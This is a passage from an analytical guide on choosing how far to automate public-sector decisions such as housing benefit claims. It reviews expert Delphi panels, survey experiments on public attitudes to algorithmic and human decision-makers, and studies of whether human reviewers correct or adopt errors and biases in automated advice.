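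Even separate studies may share assumptions. *TO AI or not to AI* (Voskens, 2023), the study that deals most directly with levels, is a thesis on the criteria and trade-offs that determine a responsible level of automation in smaller Dutch public organisations, such as municipalities. De Vries's supervisor from Councyl also mentored Voskens. Roehl co-supervised Huynh, who used Roehl's six types to classify what the interviewees described. Such overlap is common in a small field and isn't improper, but if these studies agree, a guide shouldn't count each one as independent evidence.

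Expert interviews usually leave out the people whose claims are at stake. Roehl acknowledges having interviewed no citizens, firms or lower-ranking civil servants. De Vries did better by including a client's perspective among the eight roles interviewed. Kersing (2026), in *The Digital Welfare State*, argues that data-driven government should be "informed by lived experience" and open to meaningful challenge. Consulting the people affected has practical as well as democratic value. A tenant, for example, can tell the housing office that she did not know a waiver existed, or that she borrowed money at high interest while she waited for a decision.

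Adding one tenant to a panel of nine would achieve little, because a single rating hardly changes the median. The office would learn more by asking a group of tenants separately and publishing their answers next to the experts'. If the two groups disagree about which refusals are serious, the guide should record the disagreement instead of averaging their ratings together.

### What agreement is worth

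The automation specialists agreed with remarkable speed. After an open first round, Farinha and colleagues had 33 criteria, which the panel rated for importance from 1 to 5. The researchers used a *fuzzy Delphi*, which turns each rating into three numbers to allow for vagueness. A rating of 4, for example, becomes 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. They then calculated each expert's distance from the group,

d = √{[(m₁ − c₁)² + (m₂ − c₂)² + (m₃ − c₃)²] / 3},

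where the m's are the group's averages and the c's are the expert's own three numbers. A criterion met the threshold for consensus if the average distance was no more than 0.2. Five of the 33 met it in the second round. The researchers sent out the same questionnaire again, and all 33 met it. They dropped one criterion because too few individual experts were close to the average, which left 32.

The panel's average ratings barely changed, with each criterion's average moving by less than half a point on the five-point scale, but individual ratings moved closer together. Some experts may have reconsidered, while others may just have drifted towards the middle. Dropout may also have contributed, since three fewer people answered and people with unusual views may be quicker to drop out.

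The threshold is also easy to meet. One step on the rating scale equals a distance of 0.2. If half a panel rated a criterion 3 and the other half rated it 5, the average would be 4 and every expert would be exactly 0.2 from it. The panel would count as in full agreement, even though half its members thought the criterion extremely important and half thought it middling.

Farinha and colleagues then turned the ranking into weights, which exaggerated small differences in the ratings. Feasibility had the highest average rating, about 4.8, and the number of users had the lowest, about 3.5. The weights for these two criteria are 0.32 and 0.01, so feasibility counts 32 times as much, although nobody on the panel said it was that much more important.

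To test the weighted criteria, the researchers asked six organisations in what order an expert would automate three processes. Scores based on the criteria gave the same order in five of the six. So the criteria can reproduce experts' choices, which may help a beginner. The test doesn't show that automating the processes in that order worked well.

By contrast, an international panel on AI ethics agreed to some extent on the main problems, such as bias and the misuse of data, but not on what to do about them. For *Exploring ethics and human rights in artificial intelligence*, Stahl, Brooks and colleagues (2023) invited 231 experts and received 41, 26 and 43 usable responses in three rounds between October 2019 and October 2020. In the last round, respondents could each pick three of 15 measures. Systematic testing of AI systems was the most popular choice, but only 16 of the 43 picked it.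 Those who did named different bodies to carry it out, from "global experts" to industry.

The result is harder to interpret because the group of respondents changed between rounds. At least 17 people in the last round had not given a usable response in the previous one. An ethics committee had required anonymous data, so the researchers could not tell whether anyone had changed their mind.

Farinha and colleagues' panel of automation specialists could rate every criterion as important, and every criterion averaged more than 3.5 out of 5. Stahl and colleagues made their panel choose, and its members came from more varied backgrounds. The automation specialists might have looked just as divided if they could have chosen only three criteria, so their agreement doesn't show that they know their subject better than ethicists know theirs.

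Agreement among experts is good evidence of truth when they reached their views separately and from different information. Otherwise, a panel can agree because its members attended the same conferences. Panels can also misjudge what will happen. Stahl and colleagues had experts rate 52 measures for desirability, feasibility and probability. No legislative measure reached the top 15, but the EU adopted its AI Act in 2024. This suggests that an agency should be careful with a score that combines how desirable a measure is with how likely it is, though it doesn't show that the experts were wrong about whether legislation was desirable.

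### Principles and cases

Experts also agree more easily about principles than about cases. Hardly anyone would object to the principle that automation should respect discretion, but Roehl's interviewees split on the details. Some said that automation evades the legislature's intention that somebody exercise judgement. Others said that much of the supposed discretion was careless drafting, such as a failure to define who counts as a person's partner, and that automation forces somebody to write a proper definition. The two groups would probably choose different levels of automation for deciding what "hardship" means.

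A researcher's summary can also make experts appear to agree more than they did. "Meaningful human control" did not stand out when de Vries first analysed the interviews, because nobody had mentioned it directly. On a closer reading, de Vries found it in remarks such as "we work with People for People" and made it one of five success factors for introducing AI. This interpretation may be correct, but an official could say the same thing and be happy for software to route applications, or even to grant the simple ones.

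De Vries sensibly checked the factors with three new experts, and mixed in some fictitious ones to see whether they would rank lower. The fictitious factors for the introduction of AI were "public education" and "system safety". All three experts considered public education dispensable. One said the same of system safety, but another stressed its importance. De Vries had drawn both fictitious factors from themes in the interviews and the literature, so endorsing one was not clearly a mistake, and they could not test the experts' judgement. The check did show that the experts disagreed, since each tended to consider factors dispensable that their colleagues relied on every day.

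The remedy is to ask experts about specific cases as well. Voskens combined expert interviews with vignette experiments, in which people judge short invented cases whose features vary. Starting with interviews and then testing cases makes sense whatever criteria they produce. Interviews can reveal that experts care about both reversibility and speed, for example, and the cases then show how they decide when the two conflict. The RAND/UCLA method serves the same purpose with its long list of specific patients. With either method, researchers should report the cases on which experts disagree, because a guide's users will have the most trouble with those.

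### What experts can supply

Defenders of expert judgement can accept most of these criticisms and reply that an experiment measures only what its designers thought to measure. A trial of routing software would have shown how fast applications reached the right employee but missed that, with nobody reading every application any more, the office had stopped noticing trends. Another of de Vries's interviewees described a form on which a citizen had written only "help" in the space for explaining the problem. An agency that hears about this before it designs a test can include such forms.

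Agencies can also consult experts when they have no data. An agency introducing a new benefit has to choose a level of automation before the first claim arrives, when there is no record of errors. Delphi panels are meant for problems like this, with little history and no precise method of analysis. Experiments also can't establish how many wrongful grants an office should accept to prevent one wrongful refusal.

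This defence is strongest on context, where officials know things that other people don't. It is weaker on values than its supporters suppose. An experiment can't determine how much risk of eviction is tolerable, but software developers have no special authority to decide that either, and tenants and legislators have at least as good a claim to decide it.

The defence also shouldn't extend to factual claims just because experts make them. Huynh's interviewees, for example, doubt that software can interpret a complicated family situation. An agency can test that claim on real files, and should test it again when the software changes. Their view that a frightened person should be able to talk to somebody is a value judgement, so a change in software doesn't by itself make it outdated.

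### From a recommendation to statements that could be false

Expert panels and guides often make recommendations such as "high-stakes decisions need human review". Canada's Directive applies a version of this one at Levels III and IV. No evidence could refute the recommendation as worded. If a reviewed decision goes wrong, a supporter can say the review was not thorough. If software decides thousands of cases well on its own, the supporter can say the stakes were not high.

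To test the recommendation, an agency has to define each term before collecting data. For the housing office, a high-stakes decision could be a refusal that would leave the tenant unable to pay next month's rent. The office should check that different officials would classify the same claims in the same way. Human review could mean that an official examines the file and can change the outcome before the letter goes out. The word "need" has the most unstated meaning. It implies that review is worth its cost and that no other safeguard would work as well for the same money.

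The recommendation then splits into several statements. They use the invented costs from earlier of £12 for a review, £8,000 for a wrongful refusal and £800 for a wrongful grant.

| What the recommendation assumes | Statement to test | What would prove it false |
|---|---|---|
| Review corrects enough errors | Reviewing high-stakes refusals prevents losses of more than £12 per review | The losses prevented, minus those that officials cause by changing correct refusals, come to £12 or less per review |
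| High stakes are the right trigger | Reviewing these refusals prevents more loss than reviewing the same number of claims about which the software is least certain | Reviewing the uncertain claims prevents as much loss or more |
| No other safeguard does as well | Review prevents more loss than spending the same money on faster appeals | Faster appeals prevent as much loss or more |
| The delay is harmless enough | Waiting for review causes less loss than review prevents | Arrears and evictions during the wait cancel out the gain |
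| An official really considers the person | Officials speak to the tenant before at least 90 percent of high-stakes refusals | Records and a survey of tenants show a lower figure |

The first statement can be tested without re-examining every file. The office records what the software proposed and what the official then decided. Where the two are the same, review has not changed the outcome, so only the cases that officials changed need checking for this test. A separate team establishes the correct answer in those cases, without knowing which answer came from the software.

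Suppose officials review 10,000 high-stakes refusals, at a cost of £120,000, and turn 60 of them into grants. If 40 of those changes are right and 20 are wrong, review has prevented £320,000 of losses and caused £16,000. The net benefit of £304,000 is well above the cost, so the statement holds. If only 15 are right and 45 are wrong, the net benefit is £84,000, which is less than the cost. The statement is then false for this decision, these officials and this software, though it could still be true elsewhere. With totals this small, a few cases can change the answer, so the office should set the sample size in advance and allow for chance.

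The results can also be mixed. Review might prevent much more loss than it costs, but less than the same effort would prevent if spent on the uncertain claims. In that case, the experts were right that officials catch errors but wrong about which claims officials should review, and the guide should keep the review but change what triggers it.

The argument from dignity is that a person should consider the case before a tenant loses her home, and counting errors can't refute it. A guide that relies on this argument should say so, state who made that choice, and keep the argument separate from claims about accuracy. The office can still check whether the official who signs the refusal has spoken to the tenant.

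## What can survey experiments show about the right level?

Experts who recommend human review often assume that the public wants it. Surveys can test this, but people tend to give respectable answers when asked directly about their values. Bansak and Paulson (2024), in *Public attitudes on performance for algorithmic and human decision-makers*, surveyed about 9,000 Americans. Just over half considered who should decide which defendants to release before trial, and the rest considered bank loans. Among those asked about pretrial release, 26 percent named fairness between racial groups as their top priority, and 20 percent named a low rate of wrongful detention. But when the same people chose between decision-makers with different records, fairness affected their choices least. On average, they valued closing a 20-point gap between racial groups' rates of wrongful detention only as much as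 lowering both rates by three points. Respondents had to work out the gap themselves, which may have reduced its weight, although those who spent longer on the survey gave it no more weight.

Researchers use survey experiments to study choices like these. Some experiments use vignettes (short invented cases), as Voskens did. In a *conjoint experiment*, people see the features of a case in a table, usually for two options side by side, and pick one. In both kinds, the researcher varies the features at random.

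### How to read an average effect

Suppose the housing office asks tenants to choose between two systems for deciding claims. For each system, a computer randomly picks who decides and whether 10 or 20 percent of valid claims are wrongly refused. These invented figures show how often tenants chose a system with each combination.

| | Software decides alone | Software proposes, an official decides | Effect of the official |
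|---|---|---|---|
| 10% wrongly refused | 56% | 64% | +8 points |
| 20% wrongly refused | 34% | 46% | +12 points |
| Average | 45% | 55% | +10 points |

Having an official decide has an average effect of 10 points. Halving wrongful refusals has an average effect of 20 points, because it adds 22 points when software decides alone and 18 when an official decides. Since the computer assigns the features at random, systems with an official are on average no better or worse in other respects, so the official must have caused the 10-point difference. Real experiments work the same way but usually vary more features.

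An average effect can be positive even when most people prefer the opposite. Suppose 40 percent of tenants strongly prefer having an official and choose systems with one 40 percentage points more often, while the other 60 percent mildly prefer software and choose systems with an official 10 points less often. The average effect is then 0.4 × 40 − 0.6 × 10 = 10 points in favour of the official.

In the table, the official is also worth 4 points more when the software makes more mistakes. A guide depends on differences like this because it recommends an official for some decisions and not for others. These differences are harder to measure than the average effect. If 1,000 tenants each made five choices, the office would know the average effect to within about 2 points but the 4-point difference only to within about 4, so the true difference could be zero.

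### How much people care who decides

For *Citizens’ acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services* (2023), Horvath, James and colleagues surveyed 2,143 people in the UK in December 2019. Respondents made five choices between systems for deciding work visas and five between systems for issuing parking permits. They chose a visa system 4 points more often if an official made 75 percent of the decision than if an algorithm made all of it. Raising the algorithm's accuracy from 80 to 99 percent increased how often they chose a system by 18 points. Removing the right of appeal reduced it by 9 points, and charging £1,000 per application instead of £10 reduced it by 20. Human involvement had hardly any effect on how fair people thought the systems were.

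Accuracy and cost therefore mattered more than human involvement, but the size of each effect depends on the range of values the researchers tested. A hundredfold rise in price is bound to matter. The conclusion about accuracy is safer, because even a rise from 80 to 90 percent added 8 points.

Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, found a much larger effect in private hiring. They asked 1,919 American job seekers to choose between systems that would screen their own applications. Having a human decide with AI's help, rather than AI alone, added 27 points, about as much as cutting wrongful rejections of qualified applicants from 30 to 10 percent.

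In *Bureaucrat or Artificial Intelligence*, Gaozhao and Wright (2022) got a result between these two when they asked 970 Americans who should check their welfare applications.

| Study | Decision | Comparison | Effect of the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horvath and colleagues | Work visas | Official makes 75% of the decision, or none of it | +4 points |
| Horvath and colleagues | Parking permits, limited discretion | Official makes 75% of the decision, or none of it | +3 points |
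| Bansak and Paulson | Bank loans | Human or algorithm | +4.3 points |
| Bansak and Paulson | Release before trial | Human or algorithm | +7.6 points |
| Gaozhao and Wright | Checks on welfare applications | Official or algorithm | +10.3 points |
| Wang and colleagues | Job applications | Human decides with AI's help, or AI decides alone | +27.2 points |

The job seekers may have cared more because the system would judge them personally, whereas few people in the UK survey would ever need a British visa. That can't be the whole explanation, because UK residents do apply for parking permits and the effect there was just as small. The wording probably matters too, because it is hard to picture an administrator who processes an application "with 75% of the decision made by the computer algorithm". Even the option with no human involvement mentioned an administrator who processed the application,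 whereas the job seekers were told plainly whether AI or a human decided. The small effect in the UK is therefore weak evidence that people don't mind who decides.

The experiments' wording also limits what an agency can learn about levels of automation. Only the hiring experiment compares full automation with decision support. A percentage share of a decision doesn't correspond to any single level, since it could mean that an official checks every proposal or that officials handle some cases alone.

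Horvath and colleagues also expected human involvement to make up for a system's bad features, such as low accuracy, and found little evidence that it did. But the margins of error were roughly 4 to 6 points either way, as large as the whole effect of human involvement on visa choices, so the experiment would have detected only a strong compensating effect.

### Which official?

The person who would replace the software matters as well. In Gaozhao and Wright's experiment, respondents imagined that a government agent or an algorithm was checking their application for eligibility and completeness. Five or six years of training, compared with less than one, made them 30 points more likely to choose a reviewer, about three times the effect of the reviewer being human. (Training means something different for a person and an algorithm, so this figure mixes two effects.)

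Black respondents chose Black officials more often than other officials, by over 10 percentage points. When they had to choose between an algorithm and an official who was not Black, they showed no clear preference, although Gaozhao and Wright had predicted that they would prefer the algorithm. These results come from a small part of the sample, so the study could have missed a moderate preference in either direction.

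A guide that says claimants prefer "an official" therefore leaves out important differences between officials. If the housing office's reviewers are new to the job, or some tenants expect them to be prejudiced, adding a reviewer may reassure people much less than the average suggests. When the office surveys tenants, it should describe the reviewers it actually has.

Survey experiments can also measure officials' preferences. König and Weißmüller (2025), in *Why Do Civil Servants Delegate Empathic Engagement with Clients to Artificial Intelligence*, asked 300 German civil servants when they would let AI take over conversations with clients that usually call for empathy. Across 3,000 observations, AI's ability to serve clients well mattered most, while efficiency gains and the organisation's norms had smaller effects. This counts against the suspicion that officials want automation mainly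 to lighten their own workload, though respondents may have favoured the motive that sounds better. The experiment concerned conversations, so it doesn't show whether officials would let AI make the decision.

### Reading about a system and using one

People's reactions also depend on how much they know about a system. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, analysed answers from 1,198 people in the UK. Each person read three texts, one each about tax, welfare and bail. Some texts described officials doing the work, while others described AI doing it and listed various benefits. Some of the AI texts also warned that government had become dependent on the system, that its decisions were hard to challenge, or that nobody could see how it worked.

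The texts that only praised AI raised average trust in government to 3.71, compared with 3.21 for the texts about officials. But they also raised people's sense of losing control, from 4.14 to about 4.5 on a seven-point scale. Each of the three warnings raised that sense to about 5.4 and lowered trust below 3.21. About two-thirds of people who read a warning wanted the state to use less AI.

Wuttke and colleagues call this a risk of "failure by success". Early efficiency gains win support for AI, its use spreads, and people later discover how much control they have lost. That sequence is plausible, but the experiment doesn't show it, because participants read invented texts in one sitting and didn't experience the systems themselves.

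The texts also differed in the speed of service they described. The welfare text about officials mentioned waits of four to six weeks and overlooked documents, while the AI version promised decisions within days. Some of the extra trust may therefore be a reaction to fast service, and a comparison with a text about a fast, well-staffed office would have shown how much. The warnings were also blunt. One concluded that progress "turns into a dehumanised bureaucratic apparatus", which would make most readers feel less in control. It is more informative that readers also felt less in control after purely favourable texts, because nothing in those texts suggested a loss of control.

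One of the tax texts described officials who sign nearly everything without checking it, which is the token review that data protection authorities reject. People reacted badly, but the same text also described slow and expensive appeals, so the experiment can't show how much of the reaction was to the lack of checking.

Aljuneidi, Heuten and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Automation and Discretion*, came closer to a real encounter with government. They had 43 people use a self-service kiosk in a "Wizard-of-Oz" study, in which researchers secretly play the part of the machine. Participants completed a low-stakes task, renewing an identity card, and a high-stakes one, applying for social housing. For each participant, AI decided alone, AI decided under human supervision, or a human decided with AI's advice.

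The statistical analysis found no significant effects. In interviews, though, participants said they valued human involvement and wanted it to be meaningful, not symbolic. They wanted to talk to someone before the decision, to explain their circumstances, and again afterwards, to get help with an appeal.

Aljuneidi and colleagues take the missing effects as a sign that standard measures are limited. The small sample is at least as good an explanation. With about 14 people per arrangement, a study can reliably detect only differences of more than one standard deviation. The favourable AI texts in the UK raised the sense of lost control by a quarter of a standard deviation, and detecting an effect of that size would take about 250 people per arrangement. The null result doesn't show that the arrangement made no difference. The interviews are more useful because they suggest a question an agency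 could test on a larger scale: whether a conversation before the decision matters more to people than a signature at the end.

### Do people's judgements follow the guidance?

Survey experiments are well suited to testing whether people's judgements follow a guide's criteria. If a guide says that decisions involving discretion need an official, an experiment can test whether people prefer an official more strongly for those decisions. The evidence on this is mixed.

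An ordinary survey seems to support the guide. *Can Automation Increase Quality of Government?*, by Sundberg, Wihlborg and Denk, reports 1,801 answers to a 2024 national survey in Sweden. About 77 percent thought it appropriate for computers to decide on tax declarations, but only 29 percent for income support and 25 percent for citizenship. About 75 percent expected automation to bring less consideration of people's situations in tax, and the same share expected this in income support, so that expectation alone can't explain why they judged the two differently. Presumably they thought it mattered less for tax. But the survey can't show that discretion explains the gap, because the three services differ in many ways, and Swedes have more experience of filing taxes and relatively high trust in the tax agency.

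Horvath and colleagues did vary discretion at random. Half the respondents read that the council had little discretion and issued parking permits by location. The others read that it had a lot of discretion and issued them according to need and caring responsibilities. If anything, the result went against the guide. Respondents most liked systems in which officials made 75 percent of the decision when discretion was limited, and 25 percent when it was large.

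This is too little evidence to drop discretion as a criterion. The preferences were small, and the one for limited human involvement was significant only at the loose 10 percent level. The two versions also differed in what the permit was for. Still, people may sometimes see discretion as a chance for favouritism, so a housing office that expects an official's involvement to reassure tenants should check whether it does.

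The calculation of when review is worthwhile counts only the errors it corrects. The hiring experiment tested whether applicants think the same way. If they did, the right to have a human reconsider a rejection would be worth much more to them when 30 percent of qualified applicants are wrongly rejected than when 10 percent are. The experiment found no such increase. The right of appeal added about 16 points on average, and Wang and colleagues could rule out a change of more than 3 points across that range. Human involvement did not pass the same test of stability, but the experiment gave no evidence that its value rises with errors.

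Applicants may therefore value being able to appeal for its own sake, which supports treating hearings as a right. Alternatively, people may see the word "available" in a table and favor the system by a fixed amount, without working out how often they would need an appeal. The table also didn't show how often appeals succeed, so a follow-up could vary the success rate and test whether people's preferences change.

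A housing office could design a more useful test than any of these by varying discretion, reversibility and the size of the loss separately, then asking tenants whether software may decide alone, may only propose a decision, or should not be involved. Tenants might want an official just as much for a mistake the office could fix in a day as for an eviction. Reversibility could still be a good criterion in that case, but the guide's argument for it would have to be based on the harm it prevents, not on a claim that the public draws the same distinction.

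### From a survey to a real refusal

None of these designs can show whether a decision is correct. Researchers tell respondents how often a system errs, so their answers can show how much they dislike errors but not whether an official would catch any. Testing that requires experiments in which officials decide cases with known answers.

The best-known test of whether people behave as they say they would in surveys is encouraging. Some Swiss municipalities used to hold votes on individual citizenship applications. *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior* (Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto, 2015) compared the outcomes of those votes with survey answers about invented applicants. The closest match came from a conjoint design in which people judged two applicants side by side. On average, its estimates of each characteristic's effect were within 2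 percentage points of the effects in the real votes.

But this was a favourable case for a survey. Like survey respondents, Swiss voters judged strangers from short written descriptions, and the result rarely affected their own income. A tenant who opens a refusal letter is in a very different position. *Validating a willingness to share measure of a vignette experiment* (2025) gives reasons to expect survey answers to match behaviour less well in such cases. Its account of earlier theory suggests that intentions predict behaviour less well when people face high personal risk or have little control. Survey answers about hiring have also matched employers' real behaviour poorly.

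A refusal may change what people think of the procedure itself. *Artificial fairness?*, an experiment about policing, found that people trusted decisions more when a human had made them, but that whether the decision turned out well made a bigger difference. A tenant who accepts automation in a survey may reject it once an automated decision has left her without money for the rent, but she may be just as angry if an official made the same decision. To find out, the housing office would have to follow claimants after real decisions and record whether they appeal, complain or give up.

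Results from one country or period may also not hold in another. *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act* reports that none of the experiments in its review had EU citizens as participants. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) reports higher trust in automated public decisions in Germany than in Estonia or Sweden. The visa and parking survey predates the spread of chatbots, so its respondents probably had a different idea of what AI can do than people do now.

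### Should public preference set the level?

People have a good claim to influence how public bodies exercise power over them. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a conjoint study in seven countries, treats public preferences as critical to whether rules on AI are legitimate and effective. Preferences also matter in practice because people who distrust a procedure may not use the service or comply with its decisions. They can also stop a policy. In 2020, California's voters rejected a plan to replace cash bail with algorithmic risk assessments, after a campaign costing about $10 million that called the algorithms discriminatory.

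However, many preferences depend on factual beliefs. Bansak and Paulson surveyed people about release before trial. About 40 percent believed that humans were both fairer and better at keeping crime low, and they chose the human 63 percent of the time. About a third believed the same of algorithms, and they chose the algorithm 56 percent of the time. If people want an official because they think officials make fewer mistakes, the agency should find out whether officials actually do. On average, people liked an algorithm as much as a human only if its crime rate was 8 points lower. An agency that simply followed this preference would reject an algorithm that cut the rate by 7 points.

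Some preferences should not count at all. Gaozhao and Wright's respondents were 5.7 points less likely to choose a Hispanic official than a Black one, and no agency should recruit on that basis. Majorities can also be careless with other people's interests. Most people will never claim housing benefit, so they lose little by accepting a cheap system that wrongly refuses a few tenants. Bansak and Paulson argue that policymakers still have to consider fairness for ethical and legal reasons, however little weight the public gives it.

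These objections rule out letting a poll choose the level. They are weaker where the facts are known and the remaining question is one of values, such as how much to spend on hearings that rarely change the result. On such questions, claimants' answers are better evidence than an official's guess. But the experiments don't directly show how much money people would give up for human involvement, because Wang and colleagues warn that average effects are not rates at which people would trade one feature for another. For parking permits with limited discretion, a mostly human decision added 3 points and a price rise of £40 took away 10. Treating these effects as a trading rate would value the mostly human decision at about £12, but the 3 points were also barely distinguishable from zero.

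An agency can also respond to disagreement by letting people choose, instead of setting one level for everyone. Job seekers were 13 points more likely to choose a system that let them ask for a human from the start. A housing office could likewise let tenants choose between getting a quick answer from software and explaining themselves to an official. Some tenants don't know about the hardship waiver, so the office should still send claims to an official when review prevents enough harm, even if the tenant doesn't ask.

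## Do officials who review automated output correct its errors?

Officials who review automated output catch some of its errors, but they also overrule the software when it is right. Whether review makes decisions more accurate depends on how often they do each. Most guides that recommend human review assume that officials will catch the errors.

Suppose the software gets a share *e* of cases wrong. Officials fix a share *c* of those errors and spoil a share *o* of the correct outputs. The error rate after review is

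e(1 − c) + (1 − e)o,

where the first term counts the errors officials miss and the second counts the errors they add. Review lowers the error rate only if

ec > (1 − e)o.

In a hypothetical year, the housing office's software proposes outcomes for 10,000 claims and gets 500 wrong. Officials review them all and fix 200 of the errors, but they also change 285 of the 9,500 correct proposals, or only 3 percent. That leaves 300 old errors and 285 new ones, so review raises the total from 500 to 585. Because there are 19 correct proposals for every wrong one, review reduces errors only if officials are more than 19 times as likely to fix a wrong proposal as to change a correct one.

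This gets harder as software improves. For officials who fix 40 percent of errors, the limits are as follows.

| Software's error rate | Share of correct outputs at which review starts to do harm |
|---|---|
| 20% | 10% |
| 5% | 2.1% |
| 1% | 0.4% |
| 0.2% | 0.08%, or about 1 in 1,250 |

An agency can't tell from the number of overrides whether it meets the condition. The housing officials changed 485 proposals. If all 485 changes had been corrections, the override rate would have been the same, but only 15 errors would have remained. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026) uses how often reviewers reject recommendations to judge whether oversight is merely nominal. A rate near zero suggests that review changes little, but a high rate could mean that officials are fixing errors or adding them.

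The office should also measure *c* and *o* separately for proposed refusals and proposed grants, because a wrongful refusal and a wrongful grant differ in cost. If all 10,000 proposals had been refusals, officials would have prevented 200 wrongful refusals and caused 285 wrongful grants. At the invented costs of £8,000 per wrongful refusal and £800 per wrongful grant, review would be well worth doing, even though it increased the number of errors. If all the proposals had been grants, officials with the same *c* and *o* would have prevented 200 wrongful grants and caused 285 wrongful refusals, so review would have done great harm.

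### Are people and software better together?

An agency whose officials now decide alone wants to know whether software would improve their decisions, while one considering full automation wants to know whether officials would improve on the software. The answers can differ. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone by 0.23.

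The results depended largely on whether people or the AI system were better at the task to begin with. One experiment used the same design and an equally accurate AI system for different tasks, including these two.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI's advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% correct | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% correct | 73% | 90% |

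The AI's advice made people much better at spotting fake reviews, but for every 100 reviews they introduced four more errors into the AI's answers than they corrected. With the birds, they corrected 17 more than they introduced. Across all the experiments, people and AI together outperformed people alone by 0.46 when people were better than the AI, and fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves. If so, human review works best on tasks that people do better than the AI, where an agency has the least reason to consider full automation.

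Those experiments mostly tested systems from before generative AI, so their accuracy figures are out of date. The same researchers published a follow-up on generative AI in October. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find the experiments and extract 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53. In the 171 results that also measured the AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.35. The margins of error for this shortfall and the earlier one overlap, so the gap may not have grown, though it remains.

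Both analyses mix very different tasks, and the newer one counts gains in speed and creative quality as well as accuracy. Humans checked the agents' work on only 30 papers at each stage. Choosing the better partner after seeing the results also slightly overstates that partner's performance when the two are close. These limitations don't explain a shortfall as large as the one found where AI was stronger.

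Explanations are a popular remedy, but the evidence for them is mixed. They made no significant difference in the 2024 analysis. In the 2026 analysis, people gained more from AI when its output came with explanations, but Vaccaro and colleagues do not report that explanations helped people and AI together outperform the better of the two alone. Dividing the work between people and AI was associated with better results on both measures in that analysis, though the experiments that divided the work may also have differed in other ways that explain the link. The result fits the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, in which sending only the uncertain cases to people produced nearly all of the gain.

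### Do officials defer to software?

Officials may miss errors because of automation bias, which Green divides into two forms. In an *omission error*, a person fails to act because the software gave no alert, as when a housing official never asks about hardship because there is no prompt on the screen. In a *commission error*, a person follows wrong advice despite evidence against it, such as a payslip in the file that contradicts the recorded income.

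Green surveyed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restricted "solely" automated decisions, 14 stressed that officials keep their discretion, and seven required human involvement to be "meaningful". Green concluded that the vast majority of research suggests people can't reliably do what any of these policies ask. For example, London police using live facial recognition judged its matches correct about three times as often as they were. Current software may make fewer errors than the older systems in that research, but that does not show that people have become better at spotting the errors that remain.

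*Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022) reports an experiment with less simple results. Dutch participants acted as members of a school board and chose which of three teachers would lose her job. Each teacher had a written evaluation from a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted her future performance. The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst evaluation, so participants had to choose which to believe. Half read that an algorithm had produced the scores, and half that consultants had.

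| Participants | Followed the algorithm's score | Followed the consultants' score |
|---|---|---|
| 605 citizens | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| 904 citizens | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| 1,345 civil servants | 4.8% | 8.6% |

Citizens treated the algorithm and human experts alike, and civil servants trusted the algorithm less. These results are evidence against a general tendency to defer to software more than to human experts. They are weaker evidence on whether officials catch errors, because the teachers were invented and there was no right answer. All participants had read that the scores were 95 percent accurate, and about nine in ten ignored them, so they may have trusted the scores too little. The conflicting evidence was also on the same screen, whereas a housing official may have to open an attachment to find it after approving 70 correct proposals that day.

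Officials may also follow advice more readily when it matches a stereotype, which Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call *selective adherence*. In the second study, each participant saw the same low score for a teacher with either a Moroccan or a Dutch surname. Participants of Dutch descent dismissed the teacher 12.3 percent of the time when the surname was Moroccan and 8.6 percent when it was Dutch. The evidence is borderline, because the difference is statistically significant only in a test that counts differences in the predicted direction alone. The gap was 6.7 percentage points among those who thought the score came from a person and 1 point among those who thought it came from an algorithm, though chance could explain that contrast.

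The pattern reversed among civil servants, who dismissed the Moroccan-Dutch teacher 5 percent of the time and the Dutch teacher 8.3 percent. The survey took place in February 2021, weeks after the Dutch government had resigned over the childcare benefits scandal. Tax officials had wrongly accused families of fraud, with the help of an algorithm that used nationality to select applications for checking. Many civil servants mentioned the scandal in their answers, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think it made them more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but the study cannot show how long such an effect lasts or whether it extends to real cases.

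According to *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), an earlier experiment by Sele and Chugunova found that people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to intervene when its recommendations were least accurate. If housing officials behave the same way, they will be less likely to correct large mistakes in an award than small ones.

### Can reviewers stop discrimination?

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a study by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested whether reviewers counteract a biased system. The researchers first had 528 people in Italy and Germany add up numbers and play a game about repaying a loan, then trained models to predict who would do well. The "generic" models used gender and nationality and favoured men and Germans, while the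 "fair" models used neither attribute. In summer 2023, 1,411 personnel and banking professionals chose one person from each of 12 pairs of these participants, either unaided or with advice from one of the models, and earned money if the people they chose had performed well.

The professionals followed the discriminatory AI as readily as the fair one. They favoured women when they had no advice, showed no such preference with the fair AI, and discriminated against women and Italians with the discriminatory one. Yet they didn't follow either AI closely. Even when the advice clearly favoured one applicant, they chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the problem as algorithm aversion, meaning reluctance to use an algorithm's advice, instead of automation bias. The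 two problems can occur together, since these professionals ignored the AI too often and still picked up its prejudices.

The researchers had told participants that relying on the generic AI might lead them to discriminate, so a housing office may not be able to solve the problem with an on-screen warning. Some participants may have accepted the discrimination knowingly, because the generic models predicted performance more accurately and participants were paid for results. Real employers have similar incentives, and in interviews participants said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. A public body can at least tell its staff not to put its interests ahead of fairness.

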